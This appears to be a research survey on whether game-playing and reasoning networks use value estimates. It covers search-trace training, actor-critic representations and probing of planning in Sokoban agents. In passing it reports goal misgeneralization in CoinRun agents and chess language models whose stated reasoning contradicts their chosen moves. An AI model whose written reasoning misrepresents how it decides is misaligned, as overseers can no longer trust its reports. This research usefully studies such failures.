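In solved games, networks make mistakes both in rarely visited positions, which suggests gaps in what they have learned, and on the opening move, which suggests poor evaluation somewhere in the training loop. None of these errors shows whether the policy head itself calculated a wrong value or learned the move that a mistaken search preferred.

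### Agreement between the heads

Suppose a value head rates the position after move A at +0.6 and the position after move B at −0.2, and the policy head prefers A. The two heads could agree without the policy having used the values, because both learned from the same games, and the search that trained the policy used the value head's estimates to choose its moves. They would tend to agree even if the policy had memorized the search's choices.

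To compare architectures, Silver and colleagues trained some policy and value networks separately on the same set of self-play games. Even if such a pair agreed in every position, the policy network couldn't have used the value network's output, because the two shared no layers. Similarly, Grupen and colleagues' changes to training could bring the policy and value outputs closer together without making either depend on the other.

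Disagreement doesn't settle the question either, because the policy might still compare moves using information elsewhere in the network. Only intervening on that information can show whether the policy uses it.

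## Training on the search process instead of its result

AlphaZero's policy head learns from the result of a search, so any evaluation behind its choices is hidden in its activations. Researchers can instead train a model on a written record of the search, called a trace, which lists the candidates the search considered and sometimes the values it gave them. The model then writes out a search before it answers, and readers can compare its answer with any values it wrote.

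### Turning a search into text

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict each token (a word or symbol) from the tokens before it, so a search tree must be written as a single sequence before a transformer can train on it. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) did this for the path-finding algorithm A*. For each maze square it reaches, A* adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining that ignores the walls. It then explores the square with the lowest total.

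The trace has one entry for each operation. When A* adds a square to its list of candidates, the entry consists of the word "create," the square's coordinates, and the two numbers. When A* explores the square, a similar entry begins with "close." In one small maze, the start is at (0, 2) and the goal is at (1, 0), so the trace begins "create 0 2 c0 c3." Here c0 means that no steps have been taken, and c3 means that at least three remain. The squares of the shortest path come at the end.

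Lehnert and colleagues trained some transformers to output only the solution and others to output the trace first. In the mazes, the models that wrote traces found shortest paths more often than larger solution-only models, despite training on a tenth as many examples. On more than 90% of test mazes, they reproduced A*'s trace exactly, although it was often thousands of tokens long. In those mazes, the model always explored the square with the lowest total, so its choices agreed with the numbers it had written.

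The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Models with 175 million parameters found an optimal solution to 93.2% of 200 test puzzles when trained with traces and 90.0% when trained without them. If any solution counted, the rates were about equal (95.2% with traces and 95.7% without).

A* always finds a shortest solution if it has enough time, so a model trained on its traces can improve on it only by searching more efficiently. To encourage this, Lehnert and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each Sokoban training puzzle from their smallest trace-writing model. If the shortest attempt reached an optimal solution in fewer tokens than the original trace, it replaced that trace in the training data. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, wrote traces that were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s when it solved a puzzle optimally.

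### Traces from the wrong problem

The traces in these experiments were at least ten times longer than the solutions, so the models that wrote traces did more computation on each puzzle. This extra computation could explain their advantage, even if the distances in the trace had no effect on the solution.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility by swapping A* traces between mazes, so that each training maze was paired with the trace from a different one. Transformers trained on the swapped traces solved about as many new mazes as those trained on correct traces, and they did better on types of maze absent from training. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution. *Position* (2025), which discusses the same experiments, adds that accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct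 and swapped traces.

A model that writes about a different maze almost certainly doesn't use the distances in its text to choose its path. It must work out the path from the maze it was given, perhaps using the extra tokens for computation.

Swapping traces reduces accuracy more in other tasks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeated the test with grade-school math problems. On problems beyond the training distribution, models trained on swapped traces were right only 16–20% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by always answering zero. But when the researchers scrambled only the opening part of each training trace, accuracy fell gradually as they scrambled more of it, even though none of the traces the models wrote were valid. A model can evidently depend on part of its trace even when the whole trace is invalid, so researchers have to test this dependence separately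 for each task.

### Learning from searches that fail

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on searches that often failed. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. They wrote 12 search programs that used simple rules to decide which branches to explore. One rule gives priority to branches whose remaining numbers have a sum close to the target.

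The training traces included every dead end, and only 57% of the 500,000 traces reached a solution. A transformer trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for one trained on 500,000 correct solutions without the search steps.

Gandhi and colleagues left the rules' scores out of the text because they expected this to encourage the model to develop its own internal version. The scores still influence the order of the search. In the example above, subtracting 44 from 74 leaves 24, 36 and 30, whose sum of 90 is 72 away from the target. In the printed trace, the search explores this branch first, then two branches at a distance of 88, and then two at 112. The trace therefore preserves the ranking of these branches, but not their scores or the gaps between those scores.

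It is hard to tell whether the model learned any of the rules. The positions it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first search (one that follows each branch to its end before backtracking) that preferred sums close to the target. But the overlap was only 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model didn't consistently follow any one program.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either on its own successful traces or with an actor-critic method that rewarded correct and short ones. Accuracy rose by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 problems on which the original search had failed. Another of the 12 search programs the models had learned from might have solved some of these problems, so this figure overstates how far the models surpassed those programs. The models solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 could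 solve.

Brute force could have found these solutions easily. Four numbers allow about 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences of operations, so the programs presumably missed the solutions because their rules discarded the right branches. Still, the models were not limited to the choices the programs would have made. These models had also been trained on whether their answers were correct, so the result doesn't show what imitation alone would achieve.

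Later work also moved beyond pure imitation. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) inserts steps from optimal solutions into a model's own failed searches and trains the model on the result. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model trained on depth-first search traces no longer made the same number of mistakes as the original search, which suggests its strategy had changed.

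### Chess searches with stated values

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind included the evaluations in the text. They first trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters to list the legal moves in a position with a win probability for each. In chess, these probabilities came from Stockfish. The researchers divided them into 64 ranges and gave each range its own token.

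They then trained the model on written-out minimax searches, which, like Deep Blue's, assume the best reply at every turn. Suppose the text initially gives move A a 70% chance of winning and move B 60%. The best replies to each move lower these estimates to 30% for A and 55% for B, so the search ends by choosing B. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider in each position and how far ahead to look.

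Schultz and colleagues give a real example of this. The model initially rated a move to d6 highest, but after looking one step further along its top three moves, it rated a capture on g6 highest and chose it. That capture was the only winning move. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. It also played better when the researchers requested larger trees. But a correctly shaped tree can contain wrong values or end in a move that the values don't support.

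In winning positions, the model sometimes moved its pieces around aimlessly. A player who considered only the probability of winning might do the same, since many moves in such positions have a nearly 100% chance of winning. But Schultz and colleagues point out that the training searches didn't include the quickest wins, so a model that merely copied them could also have this weakness.

There is little sign that the model generally outplays its teacher. Even with an external MCTS program running 2,000 simulations per move, the model's estimated rating was 3209, compared with 3474 for Stockfish at the highest setting tested.

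### How often the choice matches the evaluation

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, measured this agreement directly. They trained language models on 10,000 texts, each of which gives a likely continuation and a win rate for each of Stockfish's top three moves in a position, then names the best move. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding either the correct move alone or also claims in the text that a program could verify, such as the win rates. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-8B.

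| Training | Correct move | Average error in win rate | Chosen move had the highest stated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written traces only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Traces, then rewards for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Traces, then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

When training rewarded only the move, the model chose far better moves, but its stated win rates became less accurate. In 28% of positions, it chose a move other than the one it had rated highest. The improvement therefore probably came at least partly from computation that the text didn't show.

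Close agreement doesn't prove that the model uses the stated win rates, either. In Kim and colleagues' printed example, the recommended move is also the first candidate in the text. If most training texts follow this order, a model could score well by always recommending the first candidate. A more convincing test would be to edit the win rates in a model's text and see whether its choice changes.

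*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found a similar problem in chess models. Models trained on the best move alone, and then with reinforcement learning, played best, but their written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models that first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves. What a model imitates before reinforcement learning can therefore affect whether its written reasoning reliably reflects its decisions.

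### Text selected by a checker

Researchers can also train a language model without any record of an external search. They sample many answers to a problem, use a checker to keep the correct ones, and train the model on those. Searchformer's later training rounds worked this way but also favored short traces. The selected text contains the answers that passed the check, but not the criterion or the rejected answers.

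Some information about value remains in how often each step appears. Suppose a model starts 60% of its answers with step A and succeeds in 10% of those cases. It starts the other 40% with step B and succeeds in 30%. Of every 100 attempts, 6 that start with A and 12 that start with B pass the check, so B's share rises from 40% to two-thirds. In general,

selected share(a) = prior(a) · Q(a) / V

where Q(a) is the probability of success after step a, and V is the overall probability of success. Dividing the selected share by the prior gives about 0.56 for A and 1.67 for B, which shows that B is three times as likely to succeed.

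If both success rates doubled, the selected shares would stay the same, so selected text preserves the ratios between Q-values but not their overall scale. Visit shares preserve the differences between Q-values but not their level. The ratios can be estimated only from many attempts, because from a single selected answer we learn only that it passed.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, the former Google DeepMind robotics researcher illustrates how little this kind of selection can teach. His example is two equally strong Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each, with one game decided by a single improved move. If the programs train by imitating the winners, that move is the only useful label among thousands that repeat what they already do. MCTS provides an improved label for every move, whoever wins.

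Valmeekam and colleagues note that the AI company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on the correctness of its solutions, so a flawed reasoning trace that happened to reach the right answer counted as much as a sound one. In their own maze experiments, this kind of training improved the solutions without making the traces consistently more valid.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes the candidate lines of play in the training text. The researchers sampled several lines for a chess puzzle from an earlier version of the model, then trained the model to write them out and commit to the best one, as determined by the puzzle's known solution. The trace contains only chess moves, with no stated values, so any evaluation the model makes when choosing a line must be internal.

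### Tree search over language

AlphaZero's method is harder to apply to language. Jang points out that its selection rule depends on visit counts, but a language model will almost never sample the same continuation twice. If every continuation gets one visit, all have equal visit shares, whichever is best. Jang also notes that a Go program can establish who won and use reliable value estimates to end its searches early. He considers it unsettled whether tree search will work for language models and thinks some form of it may return.

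The Google DeepMind team's positive results with MCTS come from board games. Adding 2,000 simulations per move raised their chess model's rating by nearly 300 Elo points. Schultz and colleagues say it is still an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation, where no engine can supply the labels.

*Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* proposes a method that avoids explicit value estimates and instead trains a second language model on preferences between answers. The paper claims that the resulting policy becomes equivalent to an AlphaZero-like search in the limit, but this equivalence concerns the policy's outputs, not how the network computes them. The method reportedly outperformed language models that use MCTS on math and planning tasks.

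## Value information measured inside actors

A language model trained on search traces may write out its evaluations, but the actor in an actor-critic agent outputs only action probabilities. To find out whether an actor estimates returns, researchers have to compare its behavior with its critic's estimates or measure its activations. Such measurements show that actors contain a good deal of information about returns, even when they aren't trained to predict them, but don't establish that actors use this information to choose actions.

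### An actor and a critic that disagree

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared what an actor and its critic had each learned. They trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents still navigated competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

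The critic's value estimates showed a related error. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor sought the states the critic valued, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, so an actor following these estimates should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

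So the actor wasn't following its critic's estimates at the wall. But every successful training episode had ended when the actor reached the coin, so it had no experience of what to do beyond the wall. The critic's baseline also cancels out of the actor's average update, so a high estimate at the wall would not by itself have taught the actor to stay there. The actor might also have had its own internal estimate of the return that differed from the critic's.

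Follow-up work has shown that the policy's goal depends on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of those levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training for expected return permits such failures when too few training levels distinguish the intended goal from its substitute. Garcin and colleagues later examined a separate matter, the split between actor and critic, inside the networks.

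### The problem with a shared trunk

In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic were separate heads on a shared convolutional network. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) describes this arrangement as the usual way to learn representations in actor-critic methods. Value information in the shared network is as hard to interpret as in AlphaZero's shared trunk, because training the critic could have put it there. Probing only the actor's own layers doesn't always help, because in some agents the only such layer is a linear one that outputs the action preferences.

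Researchers can give the actor and critic separate networks, but this may produce a much weaker agent. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, tried this with PPO on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games (including CoinRun) with randomly generated levels, and concluded that sharing a network was critical in these games. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the separate networks made no visible progress on many of the games. They attribute this to the policy gradient, which is too sparse and noisy to teach a network to interpret images, whereas errors in value prediction provide a denser signal. A separated actor could therefore lack value information simply because it never learned to play.

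Some algorithms solve this problem by giving the separate actor another training signal about returns, which brings back the original ambiguity. The PPO agents of Garcin and colleagues are more informative because their separated actors had no such signal and still outperformed agents with a shared trunk. Separation may have worked this time because of the number of training passes. The separated agents made one pass over each batch of experience to train the actor and nine to train the critic, while the shared agents made three passes for both. Cobbe and colleagues had also found that actors gain little from more than one pass and that critics benefit from more. This difference weakens the comparison, because the two kinds of agent differed in training schedule as well as architecture.

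### Measuring what each network carries

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They used PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and DCPG, a PPG variant introduced in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They ran each algorithm both with a shared representation and with separate ones. After training, they calculated the mutual information between the activations and four quantities.

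Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty. If the return is equally likely to be any of four amounts, its entropy is 2 bits. Activations that reveal only whether it is one of the two higher amounts carry 1 bit of information about it. Activations are continuous, so the researchers estimated mutual information from nearest neighbors among 4,096 moments of play. Roughly, the estimate is high if moments with similar activations lead to similar returns. The returns were the discounted rewards the agent went on to collect, not the critic's predictions.

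The table shows the results for PPO. Each figure is the change measured when the actor and critic have separate representations, relative to the single representation they share in the baseline agent.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Identity of the game level | −20% | +35% |
| Action taken between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
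| Whether two moments were successive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes suggest that the actor and critic specialize. The critic's representation carries more information about which level the agent is in and how one moment leads to the next, while the actor's carries less of both and more about actions. Surprisingly, the separate actor carried 37% more information about returns than a trunk trained partly to predict them, even though the actor was never trained to do so.

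Garcin and colleagues also estimated how much information about returns the screen images contained, and what fraction of it reached the actor's representation. The fraction was nearly the same in the shared agents (89.3% ± 2) and the separated ones (90.1% ± 4). The actor's information about returns therefore increased mainly because the separated agents played differently and encountered situations whose images contained more of it, not because the actor had become better at extracting it.

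Their explanation is that a separate critic's advantage estimates bias the actor's updates towards situations that are informative about returns. They also considered whether the actor learns from the advantages to extract the same information as the critic, but the nearly constant fraction counts against this, at least for PPO. Better play might also have contributed. If an agent finishes levels more reliably, its returns depend less on luck and more on how far it still has to go, which may be visible on the screen.

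### Ideal actors and real ones

In theory, an actor may not need any value information. In Garcin and colleagues' assembly-line example, the ideal actor has only two internal states, "accept" and "reject." These states carry no information about the return as long as defects are equally common at every point on the line and in every level.

The ideal critic has one state for each possible value and doesn't need to encode whether the current part is defective. An actor given only those states couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones. Accepting a defective part ends the episode, so the actor's best strategy would be to reject every part. Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared representation therefore generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic.

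One reason real actors carry so much information about returns is that PPO doesn't reward an actor for having a small representation. An actor that extracts the positions of enemies, platforms and the player will usually carry some information about the return, whether or not it estimates the return.

Even the choice of action can reveal something about the expected return. Suppose a player spends half of a game near the goal, where the expected return is high, and half far away, where it is low. The player jumps 75% of the time near the goal and 25% of the time far from it. An actor that represented only whether to jump would then carry about 0.19 bits of information about whether the expected return is high or low, out of a possible 1 bit.

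Another possibility is that actors keep value information because they use it. The PPO actors did discard other information: 52.3% of the available information about level identity reached the actor in separated agents, compared with 65.2% in shared ones. But this selectivity would also arise if returns depended on the objects an actor has to track, while level identity depended largely on background details it can ignore.

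### Why information does not show use

A network that only copied the screen image would retain 100% of the information about returns without evaluating anything, so high mutual information, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the choice of action depends on value. The figure of about 90% is also imprecise, because the estimator sometimes understates the information in complex images, which makes the fraction look larger than it is.

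The measurements also concern V, but an actor can compare actions without it. An actor could even represent V accurately without knowing which action is best, like an inspector who knows how many parts are left but can't see the current one.

PPG is an unusually direct example of adding value information without changing behavior. Its training alternates between two phases. The policy phase trains separate actor and critic networks, much as PPO does. After 32 rounds of the policy phase, an auxiliary phase trains an extra head on the actor's network to predict returns, while a penalty discourages changes to the action probabilities. Cobbe and colleagues say this head serves only to improve the actor's representation. To the extent that the penalty works, the actor comes out of the auxiliary phase with more information about returns and the same policy as before.

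Performance also does not reliably rise with the amount of value information. Garcin and colleagues added a training objective called MICo, which arranges the activations so that distances between them reflect differences in value. In PPO actors, MICo raised the fraction of value information extracted from 90.1% to 98.6% and that of level information from 52.3% to 84.7%, but it generally made the agents play worse. Training DCPG actors to predict how the game would change lowered the fraction of value information from about 92% to 81% (with sizable margins of error) but improved their performance.

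These objectives change much else in the network, so they don't prove that value information is useless to an actor. To settle that, researchers would need to intervene on the value information inside a trained actor, as they have done with plans inside recurrent actors.

### Does adding value to the actor help?

If actors rely on value information, one might expect them to improve when training supplies more of it. The evidence conflicts. PPG learned significantly faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the features the actor learns from value prediction, though the additional training also makes the critic more accurate. *DNA* (2022) uses a similar design, which trains a separate value network first and then distills it into the actor under a constraint.

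Raileanu and Fergus, by contrast, argue that value prediction can teach an actor the wrong features. They give an example from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right and worth 10 points. Two levels begin with equivalent scenes, one on a black background and the other on a blue one. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish the first and 50 to finish the second. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening scenes are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

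The right action is the same in both levels, but the scene doesn't show how long each level is. To predict the two values accurately, a network has to memorize something like "black backgrounds are worth more." If the actor shares that representation, its choices may also depend on the background, and it would then play badly in new levels. A similar problem can arise outside games. In *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), the return depends strongly on how much of the run has passed and how much of the budget remains.

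Garcin and colleagues make the argument more precise with a bound on how much an agent's average return can fall when it moves from its training levels to the full range of levels:

drop in return ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|)

I(Z; L) is the information that the actor's activations carry about level identity, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is twice the largest possible value. With 200 training levels and values of at most 10, if the actor's activations always identified the level, they would carry about 5.3 units of information (using natural logarithms), and the bound would be about 4.6 points. Halving the information would lower the bound to about 3.3. Value information adds to I(Z; L) only when it is specific to particular levels. The bound is only an upper limit on the drop, so an actor with a high I(Z; L) may still generalize well.

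Raileanu and Fergus's solution, DAAC, separates the networks and trains the actor to predict advantages instead of values. Advantages vary less with the number of steps left, so predicting them makes the actor less likely to memorize levels. The table shows scores across all 16 Procgen games, with PPO's score set to 100.

| Algorithm | What the actor learns to predict | Training levels | New levels |
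|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | Value | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | Advantage | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |

PPG did better on the levels it had trained on, and DAAC did better on new ones, as expected if value prediction encourages memorization. In a test on four games, a version of DAAC that predicted values instead of advantages did worse than DAAC on new levels, so separating the networks doesn't account for the whole gain. But predicting advantages may not be essential. When Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to their own actors, it made no noticeable difference to performance.

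Raileanu and Fergus also report that PPO agents with larger value errors generalized better. This is weaker evidence, because they produced the differences in value error by varying the number of training levels from 200 to 10,000. More levels make values harder to memorize and also teach a more general policy, so value error and generalization could rise together even if value prediction didn't harm the actor.

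The variety of the training data may explain why PPG benefits from value prediction anyway. Its auxiliary phase draws on 32 rounds of experience at once, which makes it harder to predict returns from the quirks of a few levels. Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data and found that performance and the actor's value information rose only when the auxiliary phase used large, diverse batches. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) also identifies data diversity and the penalty for changing the policy as the two factors that matter most.

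Garcin and colleagues suggest that an actor benefits from learning features that hold across levels, and that whether those features predict returns matters less. If they are right, PPG's success shows that predicting returns is a good way to learn to interpret the screen, but not that the actor compares returns when it acts.

IDAAC, a variant of DAAC, also discourages the actor from keeping some of the information on which returns depend. During training, a second network receives the actor's activations from two moments in the same episode and is trained to predict which came first, while the actor is trained to prevent it from doing so. In a game like Ninja, hiding the order of events also hides how many steps remain, and therefore most of what determines the return. IDAAC scored 163.7 ± 6.1 on new levels, about the same as DAAC. If the training removed the information as intended, these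 actors could play as well as DAAC's without representing how close they were to the reward, although they still learned to predict the advantages of their actions.

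## Planning found inside Sokoban-playing actors

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Researchers have found plans inside actors trained on this game, and have edited those plans to see whether the actors' moves change. The measurements of value information in Procgen actors didn't include this kind of test.

### A network with no search built in

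The actors use DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), an architecture introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). DRC has no built-in planning algorithm, so any planning had to be learned through ordinary reinforcement learning.

Each layer of a DRC network stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbors using small grids of learned weights, called kernels. The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times before each move, and each run is called an internal tick. The weights are the same at every tick, and the stored numbers carry over from one move to the next.

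In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes in an 8×8 playing area. The reward was +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Ignoring discounting, a level solved in 30 steps therefore returns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points.

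The network was trained with an actor-critic method, without imitating a search or querying a simulator, so any planning it does was learned from returns and the critic's estimates of them. But the actor and critic share every layer except the last, so this network has the same shared-trunk problem as the CoinRun agents.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent will step onto it again and from which direction, and whether a box will be pushed off it and in which direction.

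Although the answers depend on what the agent does later in the episode, the probes predicted them far better from the network's activations than from the board. This baseline is weak, because a linear model that sees only one square, or a 3×3 patch, can't compute a route across the board. It is more informative that the predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some paths had a square missing.

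Bush and colleagues also saw the paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once, until the pieces met. In one level, the network first planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it planned to use for a box. These revisions suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples and don't show why it abandoned the first plan.

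### Writing a different plan into the network

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activations using vectors their probes had learned. They added the vector for "never" to several squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads along the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

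They did this in 200 levels where the agent had two routes to the boxes, and in another 200 where a box had two routes to its target. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random patterns.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe, random | Box's route: probe, random |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6%, 33.7% | 56.2%, 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1%, 29.8% | 72.7%, 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8%, 27.8% | 80.6%, 4.1% |

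Success rates varied widely among random patterns, but the probes' patterns did better in every layer. The network's internal plan also changed to match the new route. These results show that the plan guides the agent's moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Editing the direction of a box's next push changed the push accordingly in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall it later had to move away from. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock.

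The same test on the agent's own movements succeeded in only 7.1% of cases. Later work on the mechanism may explain this, because it found that the network plans the boxes' paths and then copies them into the plan for the agent. Editing the agent's plan would therefore leave the plan for the boxes unchanged.

If the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network also usually formed a better one and followed that. It may have been evaluating its plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of its resistance to the edits. They had edited only one square at a time, so the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan.

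### More time to think

A DRC network can continue computing while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the plan decoded by the probes became a steadily more accurate prediction of the agent's eventual actions. They also examined the network every million steps early in training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

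Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps of computation raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. When the network failed a level that it could solve with the extra computation, it had put the first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra computation apparently let it finish a plan before it made a push it couldn't undo.

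In some levels, the agent also gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box. It does this mostly in the first five steps, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Giving it six free thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circling. During these cycles, the agent's plans started out worse than at comparable moments and improved about 60% faster.

Circling for six steps loses the agent 0.6 points, so (ignoring discounting) it increases the expected score if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than six percentage points. The agent does not have to make this calculation to circle, because training could simply have reinforced waiting whenever the plan is incomplete.

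### How the network builds and prunes paths

Taufeeque and colleagues were less sure that the network searches. They define search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and picking the one with the highest value. They found no sign of the last two steps, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

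Their follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), examines the network's weights and comes closer to the opposite conclusion. It identifies path channels, each representing one direction of movement. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels hold moves due within about 10 steps and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can plan to push boxes across the same square twice in different directions.

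A path begins as a few active squares next to a box or a target. At each update, one set of kernels extends the path by a square in the same direction, and a weaker set starts a turn. Walls and targets add negative numbers that stop the path from running through them. Since the kernels work both forward and backward, a negative number at a dead end also spreads back along the path and erases it.

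The researchers traced this in a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight instead of turning, because the kernels for straight movement are stronger. It then ran into a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back to the fork and weakened the straight branch, and the network then took the turn, which led to the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the straight branch was no longer erased, and the network planned a path through the wall.

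They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative square. It prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected because negative numbers in the short-term channels have other functions, including settling the competition between paths.

That competition takes place at each square, where the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good paths, both started at similar strength, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed path channels and similar extension kernels, and most also developed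 clear competition between directions.

### What the strength of a path measures

A planner needs a transition model, which describes how each action changes the situation, and a way to compare the results. The extension kernels supply part of the transition model, since they encode that a pushed box moves one square in the direction of the push. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* proposes that the strength of the activations along a path serves as the way to compare results. The paper compares this strength to a value function because the strength spreads along the path and determines which path survives.

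The paper now presents these claims more cautiously. Its original title mentioned a transition model and a value function. The current title mentions neither, and the abstract claims only part of a transition model, without mentioning a value function. But the main text presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that does its own searching.

The strength of a path differs from the expected return in at least one way, which is that it ignores the path's length. The researchers demonstrated this in a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both paths drawn in, each two squares short of complete. It chose the longer path, although the six extra pushes lose at least 0.6 points. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network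 chooses whichever path connects first and most strongly. Normally that is the shorter path, since paths grow at a fixed rate, but here the researchers had already drawn in most of the longer one.

The network therefore scores something closer to feasibility, meaning whether a path gets a box to a target without hitting an obstacle. In Sokoban, feasibility is a good substitute for the return, because the rewards for placing the boxes and finishing are much larger than the penalties for steps. Chess has no such substitute, because nearly every position has many legal moves and the difficulty is telling good ones from bad.

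The critic does have to account for path length, because it predicts the return. The paper suggests that it does so by counting the active squares in the path channels, although this is a guess. If the guess is right, the network encodes part of the objective and its critic uses that information to estimate the return from a plan, but the network doesn't use it to choose between paths.

The DRC network has learned more than memorized moves, since it constructs plans for levels it has never seen. Its plans affect its moves, and so does the pruning signal, since removing that signal makes the network plan an impossible path. It is less clear whether the network uses an estimate of value in the sense this question requires. Testing this would require lowering a route's estimated value without changing the route. In a path channel, however, the same number records both that a box will be pushed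 to the right and how strongly the network favors that push, so lowering the number erases the plan along with its score. This may also be why the earlier value probe failed, if it was designed to detect a separate quantity that doesn't exist.

To test the network on boards of different sizes, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its original output layer, which accepts only one size, with probes that read the next move from the grid. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that some failures on large boards occurred because activations faded as paths grew, so distant boxes and targets never connected. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the grid by 1.2 strengthened the signal enough for the same planning method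 to solve a 40×40 version of the level with the fork.

The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. It doesn't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

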